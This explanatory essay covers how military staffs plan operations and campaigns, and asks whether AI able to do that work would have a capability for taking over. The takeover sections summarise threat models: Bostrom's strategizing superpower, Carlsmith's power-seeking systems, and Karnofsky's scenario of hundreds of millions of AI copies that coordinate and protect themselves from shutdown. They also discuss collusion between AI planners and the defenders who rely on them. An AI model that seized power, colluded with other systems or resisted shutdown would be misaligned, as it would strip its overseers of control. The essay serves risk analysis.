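# AI that can do military staff planning, and whether that amounts to a takeover capability

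## What do military planners and staff officers do?

Military staff planning turns a commander's task into a plan, and the plan into orders that units can carry out. Staff officers do most of this work, preparing information, plans and orders for a commander, but they do not command the forces. AI systems now do part of this work, and writers on AI risk list military strategy among the skills an AI system would need to take power from people. The question is whether AI that can do a staff planner's job would have a takeover capability, or whether the job depends so much on someone else's authority that skill at it gives little power.

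A takeover here means that an AI system, or many acting together, gains lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, limits the term to AI systems "actively seizing power". That excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves, or where the world grows too complex for people to steer. A takeover capability is a skill that would materially raise an AI system's chance of carrying out a takeover if it tried. The skill need not be sufficient by itself, and a system can have it without aiming to use it for a takeover.

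### Staffs and their sections

Commanders have staffs because war became too complex for one person to master. The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022), written for army officers, traces modern staffs to the experts generals needed once supply, engineering and artillery became complicated.

A modern headquarters divides its staff into numbered sections by subject. In a US Army division, which usually has well over 10,000 soldiers, the intelligence section (G-2) studies the enemy, the terrain and the weather. The operations section (G-3) directs what the division is doing now and issues its orders. The logistics section (G-4) plans supplies of fuel, ammunition and food, as well as transport and repair, and the plans section (G-5) prepares for operations further ahead. Other sections handle personnel and communications. A chief of staff coordinates all the sections.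 In the older doctrine of *Staff Positions* (2014), the heads of the main sections answer directly to that officer.

Headquarters also divide the work by time. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) is a U.S. Army paper on planning in large-scale combat, written by the trainers who observe division exercises. It describes one cell that handles the current fight, a second, called future operations, that handles the next fight, and a plans cell that handles anything later. The plans cell has nine authorised posts and future operations has five, in a headquarters that may have more than 580. The paper illustrates the split with the US 9th Infantry Division in Normandy, which moved forward through another division's lines on 14 June 1944 and seized crossings over the river Douve two days later. Under today's arrangement, while the first cell controlled the move through the lines, future operations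 would have been finishing the orders for the crossing and the plans cell would have been working on the attacks west of the river.

Planning also differs by level. Tactical planning concerns battles and engagements, such as how the 9th Division's battalions would cross the Douve. Operational planning links many such actions across a theatre of war, such as those meant to capture the port of Cherbourg, which the Allies needed to supply their armies in France and which fell on 27 June. Strategic planning sets the aims and allocates resources, as in the decision to open a front in western Europe.

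### From mission to orders

US Army units plan using the military decision-making process, which has seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, course of action comparison, course of action approval, and orders production. The Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, last reissued in November 2024, sets out the process, and the *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) breaks it into detailed tasks. Staffs normally follow the steps in order and go back if new information undermines earlier work.

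When a headquarters receives a mission, its staff collects maps, intelligence and orders from higher headquarters, and works out how much time there is. The headquarters may use no more than a third of that time for its own planning, since subordinate units need the rest for theirs. If the operation starts in 24 hours, the order has to go out within eight. The guide's rule of thumb is to spend half of those eight hours on the first three steps and half on the remaining four. The staff sends subordinate units a short warning order at once, so that they can begin preparing before the plan exists.

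The staff also updates its running estimates, which are each section's continuous assessments of whether the current operation is going as the commander intends and whether the section can support what comes next. In the guide's example, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel on hand, enough for another 24 hours of manoeuvre, so the logistics officer recommends requesting 400,000 more and setting a line beyond which the brigade will not advance if the fuel does not arrive. The recommendation is the part a commander can use, but staffs often leave it out. According to a 2025 article in Small Wars Journal, commanders frequently leave meetings without the knowledge they need to decide because their staffs have shown them raw data with no analysis.

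During mission analysis, the staff works out what the higher headquarters wants, including tasks that its order implies but does not state. The staff separates facts from assumptions, lists the constraints and drafts a mission statement. It also proposes criteria for judging the options later. The commander approves the mission statement and gives guidance on how to proceed.

The staff can then develop courses of action (COAs). A COA is one possible way to accomplish the mission, worked out in enough detail for the staff to test it and compare it with others. Planners assess the relative strength of the two sides, generate options, place forces on the map and assign a headquarters to each group of units, then produce a sketch and a written statement. A COA has to be feasible with the time and resources available, acceptable in its likely losses and risk, and suitable to the mission. It must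 also be complete and differ in substance from the alternatives, which rules out the common practice of presenting one serious plan alongside two that are meant to be rejected. If time is very short, the commander can order the staff to develop a single COA. According to the U.S. Army guide, this saves the most time, but the plan then rests largely on the commander's own experience and judgement.

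### Two kinds of wargame

Course of action analysis, the fourth step, usually takes the form of a wargame, in which the staff goes through the plan in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. One officer states what friendly forces do. Another, normally from the intelligence section, responds as a capable enemy would, and the first then gives the friendly counteraction. The staff records the time, losses and supplies expected for each turn, and notes where the commander will face a decision. The staff need not play out the whole operation. It can work through the ground in successive belts, follow one route from start to finish, or examine a single critical area, which doctrine calls the box method.

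Analysing a course of action produces a table, the synchronisation matrix, that shows which unit does what and when. In a division, the plans cell plans it day by day, and the future operations cell then refines it into blocks of two to four hours. The U.S. Army paper on division planning reports that divisions skip this analysis entirely in most of the large exercises its trainers observe. A concept goes straight from the plans cell to publication, and units fight with orders that lack the detail needed to coordinate them.

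Analysts also use "wargame" for a different activity. In a free-play game, opposing teams choose their own moves, often without knowing the other side's intentions, and umpires or a computer model decide the results. No one stops play to repair the friendly plan. The purpose is to learn how people decide, or how a kind of conflict might unfold, and there may be no real plan to test. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) draws on research exercises of this kind, held at the US Army War College in July 2025 to study how players used an AI system's advice. A good result in one kind of wargame is weak evidence about performance in the other, because the staff version rewards thoroughness in checking a known plan, while free play rewards skill in handling an opponent who may do something unexpected.

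After the wargame, the staff compares the surviving courses of action against the criteria it chose earlier, often by scoring them in a matrix, and recommends one. The commander approves it, changes it or sends the staff back to do more work. Once the commander has decided, the staff writes the order, distributes it and briefs the people who will carry it out.

### A worked example

Suppose that a headquarters has to move 1,200 relief vehicles into a flooded district within 16 hours. One road is open, and the logistics section's running estimate puts its capacity at 60 vehicles an hour. To keep the sums simple, ignore the time each vehicle spends driving the length of the road. The first course of action sends everything by that road:

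1,200 vehicles ÷ 60 vehicles an hour = 20 hours

The move misses the deadline by four hours. At hour 16 the road has carried 960 vehicles, and 240 are still waiting. The course of action is not feasible, however well the staff organises the convoys, so the district needs a second road.

Moving 1,200 vehicles in 16 hours requires 75 an hour. The first route carries 60, so the second has to carry at least 15. A farm track with exactly that capacity would, in theory, meet the deadline, but with no margin. A paved road that also carries 60 an hour would finish the move in ten hours. Both options are feasible, and the purpose of the comparison step is to show the difference between them.

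In a wargame of the paved-road option, the weather can serve as the opponent. The action is to start both columns at hour zero. The reaction is a landslip that closes one road at hour three, when 360 vehicles are through. The other 840 would need 14 more hours on the remaining road and finish at hour 17, one hour late. As a counteraction, the staff places a repair crew near the slope, which no one had thought of when the staff drew the sketch. If the crew reopens the road within four hours, the move ends by hour 12. The plan also depends on keeping the running estimate current, because if rain cuts both roads to 35 vehicles an hour, the move takes a little over 17 hours and misses the deadline again.

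### Joint campaign planning

Campaign planning means planning a series of linked operations towards a strategic aim, usually for a whole theatre and over months or years. In the United States it is a joint task, meaning it involves more than one armed service, and the governing doctrine is Joint Publication 5-0. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* places joint planning at the strategic and operational levels and makes combatant commanders responsible for developing campaigns. Each of these senior officers commands US forces in a region, such as the Pacific, or for a function, such as transport.

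The steps in joint planning closely resemble the Army's. Planners still analyse a mission, develop and wargame courses of action, compare them and seek approval. But their inputs are less definite. A division receives an order that specifies a task and a time, whereas a combatant command has to translate national guidance into specific activities and military objectives, according to *Joint Planning*, a commercial digest of the doctrine from The Lightning Press. An operational planning team does much of the work. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes it as a temporary group of officers and staff from operations, intelligence, logistics, communications and other fields.

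A campaign's end point is also less definite. *The Art of Campaigning* (Bell, Hollandsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the meaning of "campaign" has shifted from large combat operations to continuing efforts that shape conditions abroad in support of long-term national goals. Such a campaign may include exercises with allies and responses to cyber and information operations, and it may never reach an end point that someone can check, such as the arrival of all the vehicles.

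### Who may decide

US doctrine firmly separates the people who plan from the person who commands. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) defines command as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment", and adds that "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters". Selecting a course of action is part of command. The staff works within what the manual calls control, the regulation of forces in line with the commander's intent, where it supports the commander's decisions, assists subordinate units and keeps outside organisations informed. The manual describes command as more art than science and control as more science than art, because control deals with things that people can measure, such as movement rates and supply consumption, as in the calculation that ruled out the single road.

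Commanders can delegate some decisions to their staff. They may authorise staff officers to set control measures, such as a checkpoint or a boundary between units, which bind the units concerned. But the manual forbids commanders to delegate the commander's intent, the mission statement, the planning guidance or the list of information they most need. Practice is looser than this rule, since the U.S. Army staff guide lets a chief of staff or lead planner issue the initial guidance when the commander cannot. In a division, the operations officer's name appears on each order that amends the plan, though the commanding general reviews the draft first. Commanders remain responsible for the results of whatever they delegate.

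Under these rules, the planner in the relief example may show that 20 hours is more than 16, recommend the paved road and draft the order to use it. The order takes effect when the commander approves it. A commander who would rather keep to one road and arrive four hours late must refer that choice to the headquarters that set the deadline. The rules don't determine how much influence an adviser can gain while following them.

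## Why is military strategy counted among the skills needed for a takeover?

Staff officers recommend and commanders decide, yet writers on AI risk put strategy on their lists of dangerous skills, and some of them name military strategy. Their reasoning starts from what a takeover would involve. They seldom set it out in full, but it comes to this:

1. To take over, an AI system would have to reach a distant goal while intelligent opponents tried to stop it.
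2. Reaching a distant goal against intelligent opponents takes strategic planning.
3. Armed forces employ military planners to do that kind of planning.
4. Therefore, an AI system that can replace military planners has a skill that a takeover needs.

Premise 1 follows almost directly from the definition of a takeover as lasting control gained against human wishes. Some of the people who stood to lose would therefore resist, and keep resisting after the first move. Premise 2 is plausible but has exceptions. A side with an overwhelming advantage in weapons or money can win with a mediocre plan. The system also doesn't have to do the planning itself. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks.

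Premise 3 is the weakest. Armed forces employ people to plan against an opponent, but the planner in the flood example started with 1,200 vehicles, a deadline and a commander with the authority to send the vehicles out. A system attempting a takeover might start with nothing like these, so perhaps only part of the planner's job would apply.

The conclusion is also easy to overstate, because a skill can be necessary for a takeover without being sufficient. A navigator can't cross an ocean without a ship, but can make the crossing possible for a ship that has fuel and a crew but nobody else who can find the way. Planning may be similar. A takeover capability has to materially raise the chance of success, and whether planning does so depends on what else the system has.

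### Strategy on the lists of dangerous skills

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put strategy on these lists with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes six "cognitive superpowers" that might help an AI take control of the world. One of them, strategizing, is for "achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition", according to *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 guide for an online reading group. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) paraphrases it as planning, forecasting and analysis that improve the odds of reaching distant goals. The other five are improving one's own intelligence, manipulating people, hacking, researching new technology and making money.

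Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that could do the work of every plans cell in the US Army would match only a small part of those capabilities. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the system forms its long-term plan in the third of four stages, after it has made itself far more intelligent and perhaps acquired the other superpowers.

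One member of the reading group worried about something closer to staff software, a narrow system such as a war planner or a share trader. It would work inside an accepted institution, like a national military or a hedge fund, where people might not stop it in time. Another member replied that if one trader came to dominate the stock markets, people would simply close them. The reply is fair for trading, since a system whose gains depend on an institution loses them when people close it, but it is less reassuring for armies, because a country at war cannot close its army.

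Carlsmith (2021) includes military strategy in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report defines "advanced capability" as outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that, done at a high level, "grant significant power in today's world". Its examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and "business/military/political strategy". This bar is lower than Bostrom's but well above the level of a competent staff officer, because the system has to beat the best people and more or less fully automate the task.

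Advanced capability is also only one of three properties that Carlsmith's dangerous systems have. The second is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means that the model is good enough to represent what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve. Software that writes out a course of action only because a prompt calls for one does no agentic planning in this sense, however good the draft. AlphaGo does plan agentically when it chooses moves in the board game Go, but it has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the game.

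Carlsmith says in a footnote that the capability threshold leans towards what is necessary for risk rather than what would be sufficient, and doubts that any threshold is both. The report's estimates are consistent with this. Carlsmith put the chance that systems with all three properties would be feasible by 2070 at about 65%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from them by then at about 5%, so the chance of catastrophe if such systems were feasible was roughly one in 13. The argument also requires that people have strong incentives to build the systems, that safe objectives prove much harder to instil than unsafe ones, and that the systems then seek power and succeed. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

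Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, other AI companies and several research institutes, list nine dangerous capabilities for developers to test. The list omits military strategy but includes two related skills, political strategy and long-horizon planning. Political strategy is the social modelling and planning an actor needs to gain and use political influence in situations with many other actors. A model might show it by scoring highly in forecasting competitions on world affairs. Long-horizon planning means making plans with many interdependent steps, adapting them to "unexpected obstacles or adversaries", and doing so in novel settings without much trial and error. Succeeding without much trial and error matters for a takeover because a system that openly tried and failed would probably not get a second attempt.

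A staff wargame uses much of the same ability, because its purpose is to anticipate what could go wrong with a plan. But Shevlane and colleagues expect the most dangerous cases to combine several capabilities, and they want developers to judge a model by all its capabilities together.

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, also counts planning among the abilities that could undermine human control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the 2026 edition as saying that loss of control may occur if systems become able to evade oversight and "execute long-term plans". That phrase refers to planning in general, not just military planning.

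In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish strategic competence from the ability to perform tasks. They define it as the ability to anticipate how others will respond, allocate resources and adapt when a first attempt fails. A system could solve hard technical problems and still be poor at this, and they warn that good results on a reasoning test do not establish reliable planning. They add that some failures need no strategic competence, because a single error can do great damage without anyone planning against human opposition. This does little to weaken premise 2, because an accident with no opponent to overcome, even a catastrophic one, is not an AI system seizing power.

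### "Strategically superhuman" agents

Nobody on these lists makes strategy the deciding skill. A writer who uses the name benwr comes close to doing so in the 2025 post *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, published on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. benwr thinks that familiar milestones such as "artificial general intelligence" leave open which capabilities would cost humans control, and proposes watching for "strategically superhuman AI agents", which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Strategic skill has at least three components:

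- modelling and predicting the world, especially individual people and groups
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building
- robust planning and the acquisition of resources over years, with plans that adjust as the situation changes

World-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen have these skills, according to benwr, who is especially afraid of efforts to build "CEO-bots, general-bots, and president-bots". The post's central claim is that AI agents will not pose an existential risk until they have human-level strategic skill, but probably will soon after.

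Strategy is singled out because a good strategist can obtain what it lacks. An AI system that can't solve a Rubik's cube can pay or persuade someone who can. If this holds for larger things, a sufficiently able navigator stranded on a beach could talk someone into lending a ship. This is the best argument for treating strategy as more than one skill among several. But the argument depends mostly on social skills and the ability to acquire resources, and a staff planner usually gets resources from a higher headquarters.

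One commenter doubted that humanity would have lost if someone built an agent with poor goals and no enforced limits, but ran it on a laptop and gave it little money. benwr replied that the definition already covers this case because strategic action depends on the situation. On this view, the agent is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups, and an agent sealed inside a simulated world has no strategic power at all. The commenter still had doubts, guessing that even the most strategically capable groups of people are not very powerful without resources, but that an AI system with better strategy than humans and, say, $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage".

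benwr's reply saves the claim but narrows it. Once resources are part of the definition, an AI system that writes better plans than any general staff and controls nothing is not strategically superhuman. benwr's warning would apply to it only if good planning could bring it the resources, which is the point in dispute.

### The objection from human officers

Many people already have the skill in premise 3. Armies train officers to plan campaigns against capable enemies, and the best are very good at it. This skill doesn't enable them to take over their own division, let alone the world. The nine people in a divisional plans cell may write an excellent plan, but no battalion moves on it until the commander approves.

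Many military officers can plan operations and have never taken over anything, so planning skill is not sufficient for a takeover. Their record is weaker evidence against the claim that the skill would help, because officers differ from a misaligned AI system in ways unrelated to planning. Most officers don't want to take over anything. An officer who did would need colleagues, some of whom would report the plot. Each officer is also one person, whose abilities nobody can copy. If these differences explain why officers are harmless, their record is little evidence about how dangerous the same skill would be in a misaligned AI system.

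### Numbers, speed and coordination

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, starts from the last of these differences in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. In his main argument, he assumes AI systems about as capable as people, each able to do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do, and asks how many of them there would be. This argument does not rely on Bostrom's superpowers.

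Developers use far more computing power to train a model than to run one copy of it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will have the hardware to run a great many. Karnofsky takes the figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and assumes a system built around 2036, which needs 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run:

10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations a second = 10^16 seconds of running time

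A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so:

10^16 seconds ÷ (3.15 × 10^7 seconds a year) ≈ 317 million years

The computing power that trained the model could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million and notes that it is more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. It is also equal to 6% of the world's roughly 5.1 billion working-age people.

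The estimate is sensitive to its inputs, which are 2022 guesses about a future system. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using Cotra's central figure for running, but keeping Karnofsky's figure for training, would cut the result to 32 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. Karnofsky says that using Cotra's central figures for both would raise the total, because the computing power used for training would also increase.

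The number of copies could also grow quickly. Copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could do research that let the same hardware run more of them. An army has to wait years for another experienced planner. Each copy might also think faster than a person. Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's comparison between neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, and processors that run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster. The ratio overstates the advantage, since a processor does very little in one cycle, but it suggests that brains are far from any physical limit on speed.

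All this matters only if the copies act together. Karnofsky assumes they do and leaves why they would to later posts. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which a population mostly avoids hopeless revolts until it sees a chance to act together and win. He accepts that people could make things harder for the AI systems by trying to switch off the servers, but expects that a large enough population of AIs would find some way to protect itself from shutdown.

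Karnofsky's argument partly answers the objection from human officers. It shows that the failure of any one officer to take over is poor evidence about hundreds of millions of workers with similar ability. But the danger in his scenario comes from a rival population with its own income and technology, and his copies are generalists that can do scientific research, write software and trade on financial markets. If someone made 317 million copies of a system that could only do staff work, the copies could write plans but would have nobody to carry them out.

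Planning plays a supporting, and possibly large, part in that scenario. Armies need large headquarters to coordinate large forces, and several hundred million AI systems would have far more to coordinate. An AI system good enough to replace staff officers might also be a general-purpose model with many of the other skills. In that case, an assessment that covered only military strategy would understate the danger, because it would miss most of the skills that made the system dangerous.

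### Defenders with AI planners

The people resisting a takeover would have AI too. One of benwr's commenters guessed that strategic agents would have only a limited advantage at first, because humans would be using many other AI capabilities. Another pointed out that if "superhuman" means better than the best groups of humans, and those groups use AI, the standard rises as AI improves, so AI might never meet it however powerful it became.

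benwr agreed that humans might stay ahead in this way but did not put much hope in it, because of an idea called strategy-stealing, which holds that a strategy open to one side is generally open to the other as well. If a new planning tool makes human staffs better, a hostile AI system can probably use the tool too. benwr's exceptions are improvements to humans themselves, such as devices that link brains to computers.

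Karnofsky answers more bluntly that a balance of power between companies and governments protects people only if each side's AI systems serve that side. If the systems have their own goals and coordinate with one another, the outcome depends on how the numbers and resources of all the AI systems, including the defenders' planners, compare with those of all the humans.

So the disagreement depends on whether the defenders could trust their planners. If they could, an attacker would face planning as good as its own, backed by armed forces that humans already command. If they could not, the defenders would be worse off than with no AI planners at all, because they would be taking advice from systems that were helping the attacker. In many cases between these two, the planners would simply be unreliable. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that systems that share a model or data can make the same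 mistakes without deliberate coordination. Two headquarters using the same model might underestimate the same fuel requirement, for example, without any collusion between their systems. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test for collusion as well, by checking whether a model can be drawn into working with other AI systems against human interests.

### Falling returns to planning

Better planning may also have diminishing returns. In the relief example, adding the paved road halved the length of the move, but no planner could then shorten it further using the same two roads. Unless there is a third road to find, engineers would now help the headquarters more than a better plan would.

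A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Maybe we could call this something like "Strategic Determinism"* has a similar doubt about AI development, and expects many of the gains people hope for from "great strategy" to come from narrower training instead. For example, a large body of software is hard to write mostly because it requires keeping track of context and making sound decisions about structure, and a brilliant strategist would have the same trouble. The writer also quotes an opposing view, that strategic ability may be the last step before AI is powerful enough to take over the world. The two views are compatible, because a modest improvement in strategy could be decisive for a system that already has the other abilities a takeover requires, even if it adds little to a system that has none of them.

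Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, questions whether much greater intelligence would bring much greater power. Bostrom argues that a relatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their great power over other animals. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom also compares the gap between a superintelligent machine and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

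Returns may fall more slowly against an opponent than they do on a road. A road has a fixed capacity, whereas a war plan only has to be better than the enemy's, so a small lead in anticipating the next move can decide the outcome. But such a lead depends on prediction, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom, argues that an AI system cannot easily improve its own predictions by modifying itself. The argument is about prediction in general and includes no measurements of military planning. Still, staffs meet the same limit when they plan with poor intelligence. If they don't know whether the enemy has mined a bridge, they will learn more by sending a patrol than by spending another night on analysis.

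## Do measures of job automation include military planning?

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A definition like this sets a threshold for the share of paid work that AI can do, and many people treat that share as a rough guide to how powerful AI has become. If the count includes military planning, a rising share gives us at least a little information about one of the skills on the takeover lists. Otherwise, AI could pass the threshold before anyone had measured whether it can plan a campaign.

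The charter's wording doesn't exclude military planning, since governments pay officers to do it. But "most" allows exceptions, so a system could meet the definition and still be a poor military planner. An excellent planner could also fail the definition because it can't do enough other jobs. What researchers count depends on their data, which in the United States usually come from one government database.

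### Where US statistics put planners

US agencies sort jobs using the Standard Occupational Classification. The current edition, described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification and Coding Structure* (2017), has 867 detailed occupations in 23 major groups. The bureau designed the classification to cover all work for pay or profit, so it includes a group for military jobs (55-0000).

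The classification therefore covers military planners, but there are almost no data on what they do. O*NET, the Labor Department's occupational database, describes civilian occupations in detail, with ratings of the tasks, abilities and work activities in each. Its entry for *Command and Control Center Officers* contains only a one-paragraph definition, a statement that O*NET collects no data on military occupations, and a referral to the armed services. Most studies of AI exposure, which estimate how much of each job AI could do or assist with, start from O*NET's ratings, which don't exist for military jobs.

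O*NET's *Browse by Job Family* lists 19 military occupations, eight of them for officers, and none is named for staff planning. The closest is Command and Control Center Officers, whose definition mostly covers running communications, surveillance and weapons systems but includes drawing up emergency plans for wartime disasters. O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* also places 17 planning job titles under this occupation, including Force Deployment Planning and Execution Officer and several posts in the plans and strategy sections of air operations centres.

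O*NET also lists planning among the duties of combat officers. Its infantry officers develop battle plans, lead units and direct the construction of positions. The wording closest to a staff officer's job, evaluating tactical situations and "making recommendations to superiors", is in the entry for enlisted specialists in command centres. Several entries describe parts of what someone in a division's plans cell does, but no single entry covers the whole job.

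The same gap affects official estimates of AI exposure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, sort 831 occupations into four levels by combining five measures. Three of the measures estimate what AI could do, and two use records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. All five rely on O*NET data. Where a measure lacked a score for an occupation, the Bureau predicted one from the other measures and the occupation's major group. That method can't produce a sound estimate for an infantry officer, because the other measures and the rest of the military group lack the same data.

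### Civilian jobs that overlap

Some civilian jobs overlap with military staff work. Operations research analysts use mathematics to help organisations allocate resources and choose between options, much as the planner in the relief example compared two roads. My Next Move's *Operations Research Analysts*, a career page that uses O*NET data, lists Air Force Operations Staff Officer among the related military titles. Logisticians manage supply and transport, as a division's G-4 section does. Management analysts study how an organisation works and recommend changes, but like staff officers they leave the decision to someone else.

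O*NET has data on all three occupations, so exposure studies can cover the parts of staff work that resemble them, but they are less useful for the rest. A civilian logistician may have to plan around a landslide, but seldom around an enemy who deliberately closes the road and watches for the detour. The civilian data are therefore a better guide to the convoy calculation than to the work of the intelligence officer who plays the enemy in a staff wargame.

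### GDPval's 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of paid work, compares AI output with the work of professionals. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes up to five occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work is digital. The test covers 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

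Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared AI work with human work without being told which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 tests, as equal to or better than the human's on 47.6% of the tasks. Developers have released much stronger models since.

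None of the 44 occupations that Patwardhan and colleagues list is military. Government is one of the nine sectors, but its five occupations are compliance officers, administrative services managers, social workers, police supervisors and recreation workers. The list also omits operations research analysts, logisticians and management analysts. The closest jobs on it are probably project management specialists and general and operations managers, who plan work and allocate resources but don't face an armed opponent.

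Adding military planners to the list of occupations would only partly solve the problem. GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one prompt and takes one answer. It leaves out work that involves communication between people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. Staff planning depends on all of these, since much of what a planner needs comes from other sections and from the commander. A GDPval task could test whether a model writes a good course of action from a complete file, but not whether the model would have assembled that file itself. Some researchers have compared AI with officers directly, which is better evidence than any list of occupations.

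### The Army officer study

In March 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US non-profit that works on AI and national security, published estimates for military jobs. Its *AI Impact on the Army Officer Corps* covers the US Army's 177 officer specialties. The Army has no standard list of the everyday tasks in each specialty, so SCSP looked for civilian equivalents and used O*NET data on those jobs. It matched 131 specialties, 81 of them strongly and 50 partially. For example, an Army urologist is a strong match for a civilian urologist.

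Infantry and field artillery officers have no civilian equivalent, so SCSP surveyed people who had held those jobs. Eleven infantry officers answered questions about peacetime duties and eight about wartime duties. Five artillery officers answered about peacetime and two about wartime. SCSP made no estimate for the other 44 specialties.

The calculation uses O*NET's 41 general work activities, such as "getting information" and "developing objectives and strategies". Each has an importance score from 1 to 5 for the job in question, and SCSP drops any activity that scores below 2. The rest receive a weight:

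weight = 2^(importance − 2)

An activity with an importance of 5 therefore counts eight times as much as one with an importance of 2. SCSP then reviewed existing AI products to judge the highest level of complexity at which AI can affect each activity. If a job requires less complexity than that limit, the activity's whole weight counts as affected by AI, and otherwise none of it does. SCSP found that AI could affect 23 of the 41 activities at medium or high complexity.

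SCSP illustrates the method with a job that has three activities, with importance scores of 4, 3 and 2. Their weights are 4, 2 and 1. If AI affects only the middle one, the job's AI impact is:

2 ÷ (4 + 2 + 1) = 2/7, or about 29%

If AI affected only the most important activity instead, the result would be 4/7, or about 57%, even though AI would still affect just one activity out of three. SCSP describes the percentage as a share of the daily workload, but the formula doesn't include the hours spent on each activity. An officer might spend five hours of a seven-hour day on the least important activity, so a score of 29% doesn't mean that AI affects two of those seven hours.

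The estimates range from 25% for infantry officers in peacetime to 64.3% for family medicine physicians. About 80% of the specialties score 40% or more. Combat specialties average about 33%, while the medical, legal, academic and support categories fall between 45% and 50%. By the same method, civilian occupations range from 27.6% to 86.9%.

Both combat jobs score higher in wartime, with infantry rising from 25% to 33.3% and artillery from 33% to 39.7%. SCSP says this is because activities such as getting information matter more in combat, and because the stress of combat forces people to keep some tasks simple. This may be right, but the samples are too small to establish it. Only two people answered for artillery in wartime, so if one had rated an activity 5 instead of 3, the average would have risen by one point and that activity's weight would have doubled. The respondents were also unpaid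 volunteers recruited on LinkedIn, who may be unusually interested in AI or in civilian careers. SCSP calls the combat results a hypothesis for further research.

A bigger problem for staff planning is that the survey asked about junior officers, from second lieutenant to captain, whereas more senior officers, especially majors and lieutenant colonels, do much of the planning in a division or above. SCSP also left out agentic AI, which can carry out plans as well as draft them. The survey's percentages therefore mainly reflect the use of AI as an assistant, and probably understate what AI agents could do.

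### How the study treated planners

SCSP's appendices show how it handled the specialties closest to planning:

| Army specialty | Civilian match | Strength of match |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist (59A) | Political scientists | Partial |
| Simulation operations (57A) | None | No estimate |
| Operations research (49A) | Operations research analysts | Strong |
| Intelligence (35A) | Intelligence analysts | Partial |
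| Logistics (90A) | Logisticians | Strong |

Army strategists help to write campaign plans and national strategy, but the job automation estimate for them is based entirely on data about political scientists, many of whom have never written a plan that others had to carry out. The Texas State Auditor's Office, which matches military specialties to state government jobs, instead puts strategists under planning, research and statistics, together with the Marine Corps's operational planners. Neither match is absurd, but they could give quite different estimates for the same officer.

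Simulation officers run the computer models that the Army uses in exercises and wargames. They do not appear among the 131 matches, and SCSP did not survey them. Operations research officers have the most convincing match of the three, but it is coarse. The Army has separate codes for trained and untrained analysts, and SCSP matched both to the same civilian occupation, so they receive the same score.

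Even a good estimate for every specialty would miss many planners, because planning is often a temporary posting. An infantry major who spends two years in a plans cell is still an infantry officer, and infantry has the lowest score in the study, at 25%. That score describes the peacetime work of a lieutenant or captain, so it is a poor guide to the work of a major who spends the day reading orders, calculating movement times and drafting plans.

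SCSP's method treats some planning as work that AI affects. It sets the limit for "developing objectives and strategies" at moderate complexity, with a three-year plan to merge two organisations as the example. O*NET's example of high complexity is a ten-year business plan. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the method counts all of a job's strategy work if the job needs a complexity of 3.9 out of 7, but none of it if the job needs 4.1. Campaign planning would probably fall above the limit because it has a long time span and an uncertain end point.

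### High scores without planning

AI could therefore score very highly on these measures without being tested on its ability to plan military operations. Including military planners would hardly change the scores. If the United States employed 20,000 full-time military planners at $150,000 a year each, their combined pay would be $3 billion, about 0.1% of what workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn. A system that could do all the work in those occupations but no military planning would then score 99.9%, and one that could do only military planning would score 0.1%. No threshold based on "most" work can distinguish between systems that differ only in their ability to do a job this small.

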